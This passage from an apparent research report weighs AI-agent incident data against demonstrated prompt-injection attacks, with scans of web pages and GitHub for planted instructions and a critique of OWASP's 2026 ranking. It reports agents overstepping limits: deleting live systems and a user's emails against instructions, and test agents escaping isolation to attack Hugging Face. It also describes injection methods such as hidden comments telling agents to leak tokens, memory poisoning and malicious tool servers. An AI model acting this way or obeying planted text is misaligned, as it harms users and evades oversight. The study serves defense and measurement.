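None of this shows that autonomy is safe, and Srivastava and Sah give a plausible reason to expect the opposite. They break expected loss down into the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the size of the loss. They argue that automation makes a failure more likely to lead to harm because nobody is there to step in. To test this, they would want more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, and a count of the underlying deployments. The registry has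 only nine field events for its two least autonomous groups.

Collecting more incident reports might not help much in judging how well human approval works, because a person who rejects an agent's dangerous request prevents the incident that would have made the news. The cases that reach a catalog are mostly those in which approval failed, so even a very effective approval step could look useless.

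### Language, place and time

Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied on English summaries for some events elsewhere. They did not record the country or the language of the source, so readers cannot tell from the registry how much this affects the record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, has the same limitation. It combines the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, but all three rely mainly on English-language sources, so together they add little coverage of incidents reported only in other languages.

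According to the same study, harms that build up slowly seldom produce an event that anyone can report. An agent that introduced small errors into a company's accounts for a year might cost the company more than one that deleted a database in a minute, but it would be much less newsworthy. A benchmark built from public incidents will therefore tend to test for sudden, obvious failures.

Many incidents also take months to appear in databases. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date harm began with the date under which a database listed the incident, where both dates were known. The median gap was 117 days, and the gap exceeded 485 days (about 16 months) for a quarter of the incidents. The real delays are probably longer, since the comparison leaves out incidents that have yet to surface.

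The registry dates each event by when it became public, and the team froze it on September 5, 2026. Its records for 2026 therefore include some older events and lack many that had already happened but were not yet public. A recent drop in recorded failures could mean only that some have not been reported yet.

### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of incidents would provide only a count. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a count mixes together, which can be written as

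reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance of a report.

If the number of reported incidents doubles, the cause may be wider use of agents, more dangerous agents, or more interest from journalists. A reporting bias cancels out in a comparison between two years if it stays constant, but press interest in AI has not stayed constant.

Their main case study is about chatbots rather than agents. They asked how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from 8 to 77, but after the team removed duplicates and general stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

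The team then estimated the totals from usage figures and OpenAI's published tests. Relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those with a harmful or inadequate response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of 1.7. The rate of such responses therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. On these estimates, chatbots were becoming safer per conversation while the incident databases showed a steep increase.

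The estimate of the rate is weaker than the millions of conversations might suggest, because it applies OpenAI's figures for its own models to every chatbot. The improvement is therefore the one OpenAI measured. After allowing for uncertainty, the team estimated a 59% probability that exposure was growing while harm per conversation fell.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would need such a rate to set prices. They combined AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits and company figures, such as the number of banned accounts, into an index of incidents. This index grew 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%.

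The ratio fell whichever single data series the team removed, but that test can't rule out a change in reporting. In one comparison, entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while business spending on model access grew 25-fold. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that companies have reputational reasons to keep their failures quiet. If companies do keep them quiet, much of the growth in business use would increase the denominator and add almost nothing to the incident count, so the ratio would fall even if the agents were no safer.

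The right denominator also depends on the failure. When NASA released data from a survey of pilots, the US National Academies criticized the release for omitting the number of flights, which was needed to calculate rates for several kinds of event. For the Replit deletion, the number of people who use agents would be a poor denominator, since most never connect one to a live database. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for making the question specific: how many events occur in a given period among subjects with a given opportunity for harm? Here the question might be how many coding sessions with write access to a live database end in an unauthorized deletion each year. The companies that run the agents could count those sessions, but outsiders can't.

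Opportunities for harm are even harder to count for attacks, because they include attackers' attempts. Attackers don't announce these attempts, and victims seldom report the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate trends for cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not classify either trend.

### Precedents in aviation and data breaches

Aviation has dealt with these problems for fifty years. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

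NASA has run such a system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report voluntarily and in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, gives limited immunity from penalties to people who report within ten days. ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports, nearly 5,000 times the number of records in the agent registry.

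Even a large number of reports can't show how often incidents happen. According to a note on the use of ASRS statistics, the several thousand altitude deviations reported each year could be more than half of the total or only a small fraction. Trends are also hard to interpret. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes a New York Times investigation that found near misses in the database had more than doubled in a decade, but could not tell whether flying had become more dangerous or people had become more willing to report.

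The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to infer distributions or trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards. NASA has used them to issue more than 8,150 safety alerts. The reports also establish a minimum number of events. In a statement quoted in doc.surf's *aviation safety reporting system*, NASA cites 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their altitude from 1988 to 1994 and says there were at least that many overshoots. Mengesha and colleagues similarly treat AI incident databases as a lower limit on harm, although this works only if curators remove duplicates and false reports.

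A benchmark author can use incidents much as NASA uses its reports. One account of the earlier near miss would have justified a warning about the approach to Dulles, however rarely crews made that mistake. Similarly, one well-documented incident can justify including a scenario in a benchmark. But deciding how much that scenario should count toward the final score requires some idea of how often the event happens.

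The public record for agents contains far fewer near misses. The registry lists only five failures that involved no attacker and harmed nobody. Agents surely have more near misses than that, but companies have little reason to publish them and journalists little reason to cover them.

In 2013, Verizon launched the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of data breaches. VERIS is a standard vocabulary for describing security incidents. The first entries included breaches listed by the US health department and state attorneys general, according to Verizon's announcement, reproduced in *The VERIS Community Database* (Dissent, 2013). The record therefore favored the kinds of breach that organizations were legally required to report.

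The curators added a bias by deliberately choosing healthcare cases and some priority cases, while picking most of the others at random. But Verizon labels the cases that were not chosen at random and publishes the makeup of the pool they came from. For 2016, 516 of the 1,996 leads, or 26%, were healthcare cases. If healthcare cases made up half of that year's finished entries, a researcher could restore the original balance by counting each healthcare entry as about half an entry and each non-healthcare entry as about one and a half.

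Builders of agent catalogs could do the same by publishing how many leads each search channel produced and how many they examined. That would correct for their own choices but not for the earlier filters, because weighting cannot account for a kind of incident that never reached the pool.

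## Demonstrated attacks compared with harm that occurred

Researchers mostly demonstrate prompt injection attacks on AI agents, but most recorded harm from agents has had other causes. ROGUE-AI's catalog shows this difference. Every catalog depends on which incidents get reported, so studies that searched the web and GitHub directly for planted instructions are also useful.

### A small overlap

Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents, of which 199 were eligible for rebuilding. The table sorts these by the kind of evidence behind them. The third row is calculated from the catalog's totals.

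| Kind of evidence | Incidents | With an attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack demonstrated on a commercial product | 89 | 88 | 76 |
| Harm in the wild | 72 | 10 | 2 |
| Vendor's own evaluation (28) or threat report (10) | 38 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 199 | 109 | 82 |

Prompt injection accounts for 85% of the demonstrations but only 3% of the incidents that harmed someone. Part of this gap is unavoidable because nearly every demonstration involves an attacker, played by the researcher, regardless of what happens to real users.

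A fairer comparison includes only the events that had an attacker. Injection caused 76 of the 88 demonstrations with an attacker (86%), but only 2 of the 10 attacks that did harm. Ten is a small number, and two rounds of labeling differed on whether six incidents had an attacker. Still, the labels would have to be badly wrong for the two shares to match.

The consequences also differ. The demonstrated injections disclosed data in 44 cases and changed systems without authorization in 27. In the wild, the most common harm was data loss, which accounted for 32 of the 72 incidents. Data disclosure accounted for 10, as did containment breaches, in which an agent got out of the environment it was supposed to stay in.

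The share of incidents with an attacker has also fallen quickly, from 79% in 2025 (50 of 63 eligible incidents) to 43% in the first ten months of 2026 (59 of 136), because incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Bazinska and colleagues released b3 in October 2025, when most publicly recorded incidents were still attacks. A team choosing threats from that record would have had much less reason to include accidents than a team has now.

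In ROGUE-AI, 62 of the harmful incidents (86%) had no attacker, partly because the catalog leaves out misuse by malicious owners. Prompt injection played a small role, and including more misuse would not make that role larger.

### What went wrong without an attacker

The two most common causes of harm in the wild were wrong targets (23 incidents) and unchecked authority (21). A wrong-target incident is one in which an agent acts on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount. For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran a command that deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data.

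Unchecked authority means the agent did roughly what its user asked but took a drastic step that a company would normally require a person to confirm. In one case, coding agents used employees' accounts to publish internal screenshots in public repositories.

Harm in the wild makes up 23 of the 25 incidents caused by a wrong target and 21 of the 27 caused by unchecked authority. Researchers looking for security flaws had little reason to demonstrate either cause.

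Another case involved OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can manage its user's email. A safety director at Meta had told it only to suggest which emails to delete. While working, the agent compacted its context, replacing earlier text with a shorter version to save space. The shorter version left out the user's instruction, and the agent deleted more than 200 emails. A filter for malicious text would not have helped, because no malicious text was involved.

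Incidents without a human attacker can still be security breaches. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in environments meant to be isolated. About 1,200 agents began exchanging messages, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached internal datasets and service credentials. No person had directed them to do so.

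### Searching the web for known phrases

A catalog shows which events people reported, but not what attackers are trying. To look for attempts directly, two teams searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for instructions aimed at AI systems.

Google published its results in April 2026. Each monthly snapshot of the archive holds 2–3 billion pages. Software first picked out pages with familiar phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then judged whether the text fitted the page or looked out of place, and people reviewed the results. These later steps were needed because most matches came from articles and research about prompt injection.

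Much of what remained was harmless or commercial. Some site owners had told AI assistants to adopt a different tone, apparently as a prank, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. One owner sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make the assistant delete all the files on its user's computer. Google considered these attempts crude and unlikely to succeed. It found no significant use of the data-theft prompts researchers had published in 2025.

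The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered the results together with a similar report from the security company Forcepoint. The headline is reasonable if "in the wild" refers to attempts, but a benchmark author who cited it as evidence of harm would go beyond what Google found.

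Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. They added pages from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Of 31,206 matches, they confirmed 15,387 as instructions to an AI system. The table shows what the instructions seemed to be for. Some had more than one purpose.

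| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI's output | 8,894 |
| Keep AI systems from using content or personal information | 4,093 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override the AI's instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The most common instruction was to ignore previous instructions and return random numbers. Only 157 of the disruptive instructions contained commands, such as one to delete a database table. Many site owners were evidently trying to keep AI systems away from their pages, so they were closer to defenders than attackers.

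The total also overstates how many people were involved. Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the instructions, and one of them, a demand for a story, appears on 1,463 pages from only two hosts. In the Common Crawl data, the confirmed instructions came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. The commercial models whose weights are not public followed the instruction in 0.6% of their runs.

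The low rates for some formats are partly misleading because long pages exceeded some models' input limits and produced errors instead of summaries. The models also had no tools, so the test can't show what an agent would have done next.

Even so, these instructions seem much weaker than the attacks in benchmarks. The 210 attacks in b3 scored an average of 0.56 across models. The tasks and scoring rules differ, but b3 uses only the strongest attacks from its game, while most of the instructions found on the web are pasted-in stock phrases. A high attack success rate on b3 therefore doesn't indicate how often an agent will follow such instructions during ordinary browsing.

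Both web scans began with phrases that researchers already associated with injection, so they could not find attacks worded differently. The EchoLeak email read like normal business requests, and a similar text on a web page would probably have escaped both searches. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the instructions told the model to abandon its task, but many of their search phrases were commands of that kind.

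The scans are likely to miss the attacks that matter most, because capable attackers have good reason to avoid the familiar phrases that both the scans and security filters look for. An attacker can also show malicious text only to AI agents and send ordinary crawlers a harmless page. Neither team could search private email, the channel used in EchoLeak. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

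### Searching GitHub for hidden text

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026), Nakibly and Babo first tried a phrase search on one month of GitHub activity, then used a method that did not depend on phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, the phrase search left 123 candidates. Of these, 116 were false alarms, such as security discussions that quoted an attack.

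The researchers looked instead for text that GitHub hides from people but passes on to an agent. This text is usually in an HTML comment, which does not appear on the displayed page. They scanned 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from June to September 2026, and found hidden text in 4.9 million. They used two language models to narrow these to 13,141 that seemed to be aimed at an AI. In 7,890 of them, all the hidden text came from the project's own templates. They reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281.

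Only 43 of the 2,281 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items scanned. Two-thirds of the 2,281 were messages that projects had left for their own agents, for instance to stop two agents from taking the same job. Most of the rest configured AI reviewers or set rules for contributors' agents. A separate search of two million project description files found attacks in four.

The second language model labeled 1,019 of the reviewed items as attacks, but the researchers who checked them by hand agreed in only 32 cases. They also found 11 attacks that the model had put in another category, which brought the total to 43. Without the manual review, the reported number of attacks would have been about 24 times as high.

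One of the 43 attacks looked like an ordinary bug report about Google's Gemini command-line tool. It contained hidden instructions for the project's agent, which checks new reports for duplicates, to copy an access token into a place where a later step might reveal it. Altogether, 19 attacks tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to use the agent for some other job, and 8 tried to forge its verdict on a report.

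These attempts were more deliberate than most of the text on the web. In 24 cases the attacker targeted a particular agent the project ran. In 9 of these the text named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the project first.

But even 43 may overstate the number of criminal attacks. Eleven came from a single account and were meant to get agents to promote its repositories. Six sent data to services that security researchers often use to check whether an attack works. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks, because the victim can't tell a researcher from a thief.

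They then replayed all 43 against five models with simulated tools. Four models never carried out the hidden instructions. The fifth, GPT-5.6-luna, followed them at least partly in 8 cases (19%). It is the kind of small, fast model that companies might well use to sort every incoming report.

| | Google | Khodayari and colleagues | Nakibly and Babo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | Several snapshots of Common Crawl | 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, plus Censys and Shodan | 142.7 million items on GitHub |
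| Method | Known phrases | Known phrases | Hidden text |
| Confirmed instructions to AI | Not published | 15,387 | 2,281 |
| Clearly hostile | A small number of data thefts; some attempts to delete files | 13 attempts to steal data; 157 with commands | 43 attacks |
| Main blind spots | New wording, most social media | New wording, most languages other than English, pages shown only to agents | Instructions in plain sight, code, most comments |

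All three studies counted attempts, and none was designed to find victims. They support the view that skilled attacks on agents are uncommon in the public places researchers can search. They provide little evidence about email, company documents or private repositories, where an attacker may have more to gain.

### Attacks that did harm

Ten of ROGUE-AI's harmful incidents had an attacker, and only two of those were prompt injections. Attackers can also use an agent to harm its owner through a malicious component, such as a tool server that a user connects to the agent or a "skill" that adds instructions for a new task. The user asks the agent to install the component, and the agent follows the setup steps as the attacker intended. In one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, a mail server added a hidden recipient to the messages the agent sent.

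Their catalog attributes 21 incidents to malicious components, counting both demonstrations and real attacks. When they rebuilt incidents, these components caused more harm than any other cause. A benchmark that only hides text in emails and web pages would miss this kind of attack. The record supports testing a wider range of attacks, as well as accidents.

A single attack can also cost more than many accidents combined. According to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. Binance says they prepared for months by holding fake job interviews, altering a developer tool and taking over some of the company's AI tools. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) adds that the attackers used an internal AI tool to reach the wallet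 systems, and that the withdrawals lasted nearly four hours.

In one of the costlier accidents in ROGUE-AI, an agent confused the units of a token amount and transferred about $441,000. The Binance theft was more than 14,000 times as large, though $2.85 billion of the stolen money was later blocked. Each would count as one incident, so the 86% of harmful incidents that had no attacker didn't necessarily cause 86% of the losses.

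The Binance theft's implications for a benchmark are less clear. The AI tool was one part of a long attack, and the attackers had already compromised engineers' computers. If the tool had refused to help, the attackers might have found another way to the wallets.

The scenario that the theft supports also depends on how the attackers used the tool. If they planted text that the tool mistook for instructions, the theft would support a scenario about indirect prompt injection. If they logged in as an engineer and asked for what they wanted, even a model that resisted every planted instruction would have obeyed them, so the relevant test would be whether the tool had more access than it needed. The account comes from Binance, which should know what happened but has an interest in describing the attack as sophisticated.

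### Does rarity in the record mean low risk?

There are three good reasons to doubt that few reported incidents means prompt injection does little harm. The first is that victims may not notice when data is stolen, whereas lost data is hard to miss. ROGUE-AI's harmful incidents include 32 cases of lost data and only 10 of disclosed data. We would expect this pattern if many leaks went unnoticed, but also if leaks were rare, so the catalog can't show which is true.

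The catalog has 62 harmful incidents without an attacker and 2 harmful injections. Harmful injections could be the more common of the two only if incidents without an attacker were more than 31 times as likely to be recorded. They would reach about that ratio if they were 77% more likely to pass each of the six filters between an event and a database. That is a strong bias, but not an absurd one when theft by injection leaves no visible trace.

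Unnoticed thefts are a weaker explanation for the results on the web and GitHub, because those studies looked for the planted text itself and didn't depend on victims noticing anything. If criminals were using injection on a large scale in public places, some would probably be careless enough to use a familiar phrase or an HTML comment.

The second reason is that attackers may be waiting for injection to become worthwhile. Google points out that criminals weigh effort against reward. Injection used to seem difficult, and even when it worked, the agent often could not carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. Agents are now more capable, and attackers can use their own agents to prepare attacks with little effort. Google therefore expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

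The evidence that attacks are increasing is mixed. Google's malicious category rose 32%, which suggests an increase. On GitHub, new issues and pull requests contained 15 attacks in June 2026, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. Eleven of the June attacks came from one self-promoting account. Without them, June had 4, and there was no clear trend even as GitHub grew by 55%.

Job applications provide better evidence that incentives matter. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of real resumes. In Khodayari and colleagues' Common Crawl data, the rate was about 10 per million addresses, roughly a thousandth as high. Applicants have a reason to influence the software that screens resumes, and hiding a line of text takes almost no effort. The low rate on ordinary web pages may mean only that their owners have little to gain from deceiving visiting agents,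 so it may not hold for agents that control money.

The third reason is that the defenses may be working, partly because researchers tested the attacks first. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before any known criminal use. Most of the models Nakibly and Babo tested resisted every attack. In the rebuilt incidents, an older model followed published injection exploits that most current models ignored. A company that stopped testing because it saw few successful attacks could lose the defenses that were preventing them. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) similarly argues, about Google's office software, that a company can't solve injection once and then forget about it.

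Effective defenses would explain a lack of victims better than a lack of attempts. When a model resists an injection, the injected text stays on the page, where the scans would still have found it. Good defenses may also discourage attackers from trying, but a vendor claiming this would have to show that attackers knew about the defenses and gave up, which nobody can observe directly.

These objections make it unsafe to conclude that prompt injection is a minor risk, but they don't show that it is already a major source of harm. The argument that attackers are waiting assumes that they have mostly held back so far. The most defensible position is that injection has caused little recorded harm, that some harm has probably gone unnoticed, and that the danger could grow quickly as agents gain access to more valuable things.

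### The comparison with ordinary software

Security teams are used to a gap between what attackers could do and what they are known to have done. Only a small share of published vulnerabilities in ordinary software is known to have been exploited, and difficulty does not explain why. Wang and colleagues describe an automated system, CVE-Genie, that reproduced 428 of 841 published vulnerabilities at an average cost of $2.77 each. Attackers don't need every working method, and they tend to prefer those that reach many victims or valuable ones.

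Companies fix vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited, but they usually move faster on those that criminals are already using. The same approach makes sense for agents. A demonstrated attack is a reason to repair a product and test the repair, and evidence of real victims makes that work more urgent.

The comparison is limited because a software vulnerability is usually a particular mistake that a correct patch removes, while prompt injection exploits a general weakness in language models. Closing one route therefore leaves others. Even if criminals never use most of the published injection attacks, they could still do a great deal of damage by exploiting the same weakness through an unpublished route.

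### What a benchmark built on demonstrations measures

A model that resisted every prompt injection would have stopped the 76 demonstrations in ROGUE-AI that relied on injection, and it would get an excellent score on AgentDojo or InjecAgent. But it would have prevented only two of the 72 harmful incidents. Preventing the other 70 would have required other improvements, such as noticing that a command would delete the live system.

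A benchmark built on demonstrations measures how well an agent withstands attacks that researchers already know how to carry out. This is useful because criminals can also use published attacks, and vendors need to know whether their defenses hold. But the score doesn't estimate how much harm users should expect, and a model with half the attack success rate of another isn't necessarily half as dangerous to use.

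A company choosing an email assistant could find that it passes a scenario modeled on EchoLeak but fails one modeled on the OpenClaw deletions, or the reverse. The EchoLeak scenario would test whether the assistant obeys instructions in a stranger's email. The OpenClaw scenario would give the assistant a long inbox and an early instruction not to delete anything, then check whether the emails were still there at the end.

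## Ranking threats with incident counts

A single incident can justify a scenario, but a team that averages its scenarios into one score also has to decide how much each should count. b3 weights them equally. A team could instead give more weight to threats with more recorded incidents. In August 2026, two leads of an OWASP project published an analysis that ranks threats by incident count and compares the ranking with a vote by experts.

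### The OWASP corpus

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of security risks in software built on language models. It covers chatbots and document search as well as agents, for which OWASP has a separate list. OWASP based earlier editions on expert votes, and for the 2026 edition it also used incident data. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) describes and tests this use of incident data.

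Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records from CVE, GitHub's security advisories, OSV (a database of flaws in open-source software) and AIAAIC. Of these, 6,639 received a usable label. The three vulnerability databases supplied 6,297 of the labeled records (95%), and AIAAIC supplied the other 342. The resulting ranking mostly reflects how often people report each kind of flaw, whether or not it harmed anyone, although Lambros and Wilson call all of these records incidents.

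Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) classified each record as one of 20 candidate threats or as out of scope. The candidates were the ten risks on the 2025 list, six new ones and four narrower ones that count toward a broader entry. The models' consensus put 2,394 records, or 36%, out of scope. These include cases of hiring tools that discriminate and facial recognition systems that misidentify people, which cause harm but don't involve a vulnerable language model.

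It is unclear how these 2,394 records affected the ranking. Lambros and Wilson later write that the classifier behind the 2026 ranking puts every record into some category and never labels one "out of scope". They also test that classifier against the same three models, so it was apparently not one of them. If so, the raw counts behind the ranking include many records that belong in no category.

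### Correcting for labeling errors

Two measurements describe how well a classifier handles a category. *Precision* is the share of the records it puts in the category that belong there. *Recall* is the share of the records that belong there that it finds. Labeled count × precision gives the number of correct labels, and so does true count × recall, which means that

true count ≈ labeled count × precision / recall.

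Suppose the classifier labels 100 records as weaknesses in vector stores, the databases that many applications use to find relevant text. Precision for this category was 13%, so about 13 of those labels are correct. If those 13 are half of all the real cases (a recall of 50%), the true count is about 13 / 0.5 = 26. The true count would exceed 100 only if recall were below 13%.

Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection and supply chain risks to 13% for vector stores. Some estimates are based on very few checked labels. The 33% for one type of fine-tuning attack comes from a single label, which was wrong. The method starts as if one right and one wrong label had already been checked, so one more wrong label gives one right out of three.

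Lambros and Wilson write that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise. This is backwards, since precision can't exceed 100% and correcting for it alone can't raise a count. Any upward correction has to come from recall. Their next section gets the direction right, explaining that a category with 30% precision has an inflated count because two-thirds of its records belong elsewhere.

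The upward corrections could be very large for the AIAAIC records. For 16 of the 20 categories, nobody had measured recall on these records, so the team assumed it was around 1%. Precision was also unmeasured, and the team assumed an average of 50%. Under the simple formula, ten AIAAIC records in a category would then represent 10 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 500 real incidents. If recall were 10%, they would represent 50. Lambros and Wilson call the 1% assumption conservative, and it does widen the uncertainty, but it also raises the estimate.

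The measurements depend on an answer key made by a single author, who labeled 1,200 records first without seeing the models' votes and then again after seeing them. The first label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, or in about 900 cases, but the final label differed in only 553. The author must therefore have switched to the models' answer in at least about 350 cases. Some of those switches probably corrected mistakes. But the blind labels were supposed to keep the models from influencing the key, and the key uses the final labels instead.

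In a separate check more relevant to agents, the classifier reproduced only 26% of the labels that OWASP's agent security group had given to 46 incidents it collected. That is a poor result for anyone who wants to use the ranking to set priorities for an agent benchmark, although Lambros and Wilson present it as modest corroboration.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 14,353 MCP servers, reports the prevalence of each security weakness both as observed and after correcting for precision, so readers can see how much the correction changes each figure.

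### Where the experts and the records disagree

The expert ranking comes from a survey of about 29 practitioners. Lambros and Wilson compared it with the incident ranking using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large differences in rank more heavily than small ones. The result was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. With only 17 categories to compare, and wide uncertainty about most of their ranks, the data can't show whether the agreement is moderate or no better than chance.

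The analysis identifies five threats with especially large gaps. The ranges in brackets are the ranks that the data leave plausible.

| Threat | Experts | Incidents | Explanation by Lambros and Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) | Companies defend against it |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) | Too new to have a record |
| Exploitation of MCP tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) | Too new to have a record |
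| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) | Many reports of deepfakes; overlapping categories |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) | A broad definition |

The official list explains the low incident count for prompt injection the same way Lambros and Wilson do: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further and says that low counts mean the defenses are working. But the count would also be low if few attackers tried or if nobody reported the successes, so it can't be evidence for the defenses. The explanation also fits the corpus badly, because CVE lists flaws whether or not anyone exploits them, and blocking an attack does not reduce the number listed.

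Lambros offers a better explanation in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). CVE databases undercount prompt injection because each entry describes a specific flaw in a particular version of a product. Prompt injection often has no faulty version and no patch, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken.

There is some direct evidence that incident counts miss cases of prompt injection. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal credentials through three companies' coding agents. All three paid Guan a reward, but none assigned a CVE number or published an advisory. Three cases are too few to tell how many others are missing, and EchoLeak did get a CVE number. But in ROGUE-AI, which includes researchers' own publications,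 prompt injection is the most common cause.

Some injections may also be counted under other categories. Prompt injection is a method of attack, while "sensitive information disclosure", which ranks near the top with both experts and incidents, is a consequence. EchoLeak involved both, but the classifier gives each record only one label. Lambros and Wilson found that it puts too many records under sensitive information disclosure. Its 93% precision doesn't rule out missed injections, because it only shows that most records labeled as injection are labeled correctly. Since the team published its labels and most of the text, other researchers could check how many of the disclosure records began with an injection.

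Many assistants save facts about their users for later conversations. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false fact or an instruction among them, which continues to influence the assistant after the original conversation ends. People were already trying this months before the analysis by Lambros and Wilson, who attribute the lack of records to the threat's newness. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make assistants remember the company as a trusted source. Most were hidden behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI".

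Microsoft observed ordinary businesses trying to promote themselves through memory poisoning, though it did not show that anyone acted on a biased recommendation. Memory poisoning was therefore already observable. But CVE would not list a marketing link, however many companies used one, so waiting for more CVE entries may not correct the undercount.

Newness is a more plausible explanation for the low rank of MCP tools. The earliest entry in the server registry that *Same Name, Different Server* examined dates from September 2025. But MCP flaws already appear in the kind of database that OWASP searched. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found 35 CVE entries directly about open-source MCP servers, and *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) analyzes 24. Some of these entries may have ended up in other OWASP categories,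 since a flaw in an MCP server can also be a supply chain problem. Even if every entry were labeled correctly, the category would probably rank low, because 35 entries are a small share of a corpus of 6,639.

If newness is the main reason for the gap, incident counts for MCP tools should rise as the technology ages. Repeating the analysis in a year or two with the same categories and sources would test this.

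Lambros and Wilson attribute misinformation's second-place rank to the many AIAAIC stories about deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. But AIAAIC supplied only 342 of the records, about 5%. Misinformation could rank second only if the correction for recall multiplied those stories or if many records from the vulnerability databases also carry the label. In the first case, the rank would depend on assumptions about precision and recall, and in the second, it would need a different explanation.

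The official list, as quoted by Invicti, describes a different danger, in which a model gives a confident wrong answer and an agent or a person acts on it. That may be a serious risk, but it differs from deepfakes, which people make on purpose. A benchmark author who cited the second-place ranking to justify a scenario about wrong answers would be relying on incidents of a different kind.

The explanation Lambros and Wilson propose for the "use as a weapon" category can't be complete. They say its broad definition takes in disinformation and deepfakes, which are AIAAIC's subjects. But at least 521 of the category's 863 records must come from the vulnerability databases, which contain advisories and patch notes, where deepfakes should be rare. Mislabeling seems a more likely explanation for many of those records.

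The gaps therefore have different causes. Counting more carefully would help with misinformation, but for memory poisoning the team would need different sources.

### Three parts vote, one part data

The 2026 list combines the two rankings, with 75% of the weight on the vote and 25% on the incident data. The team put both on a common scale before averaging them. It used the vote alone for three risks whose recall it could not estimate, including vector stores.

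This table shows how much the weights matter, using a simplified version of OWASP's calculation that averages the ranks themselves. Lower numbers mean a higher priority.

| Threat | 75% vote | 50% vote | 25% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 3.75 | 6.5 | 9.25 |
| Memory poisoning | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Misinformation | 10.25 | 7.5 | 4.75 |

Misinformation ranks above memory poisoning when the vote has less than 61% of the weight, and above prompt injection too when the vote has less than 45%. Someone who chose the weights after seeing the ranks could put these three threats in almost any order.

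According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders made this choice because the list is meant to express a consensus and because one noisy year of data should not overrule that consensus. These are reasonable arguments for giving the vote the most weight, but they would support a weight of 60% or 90% equally well.

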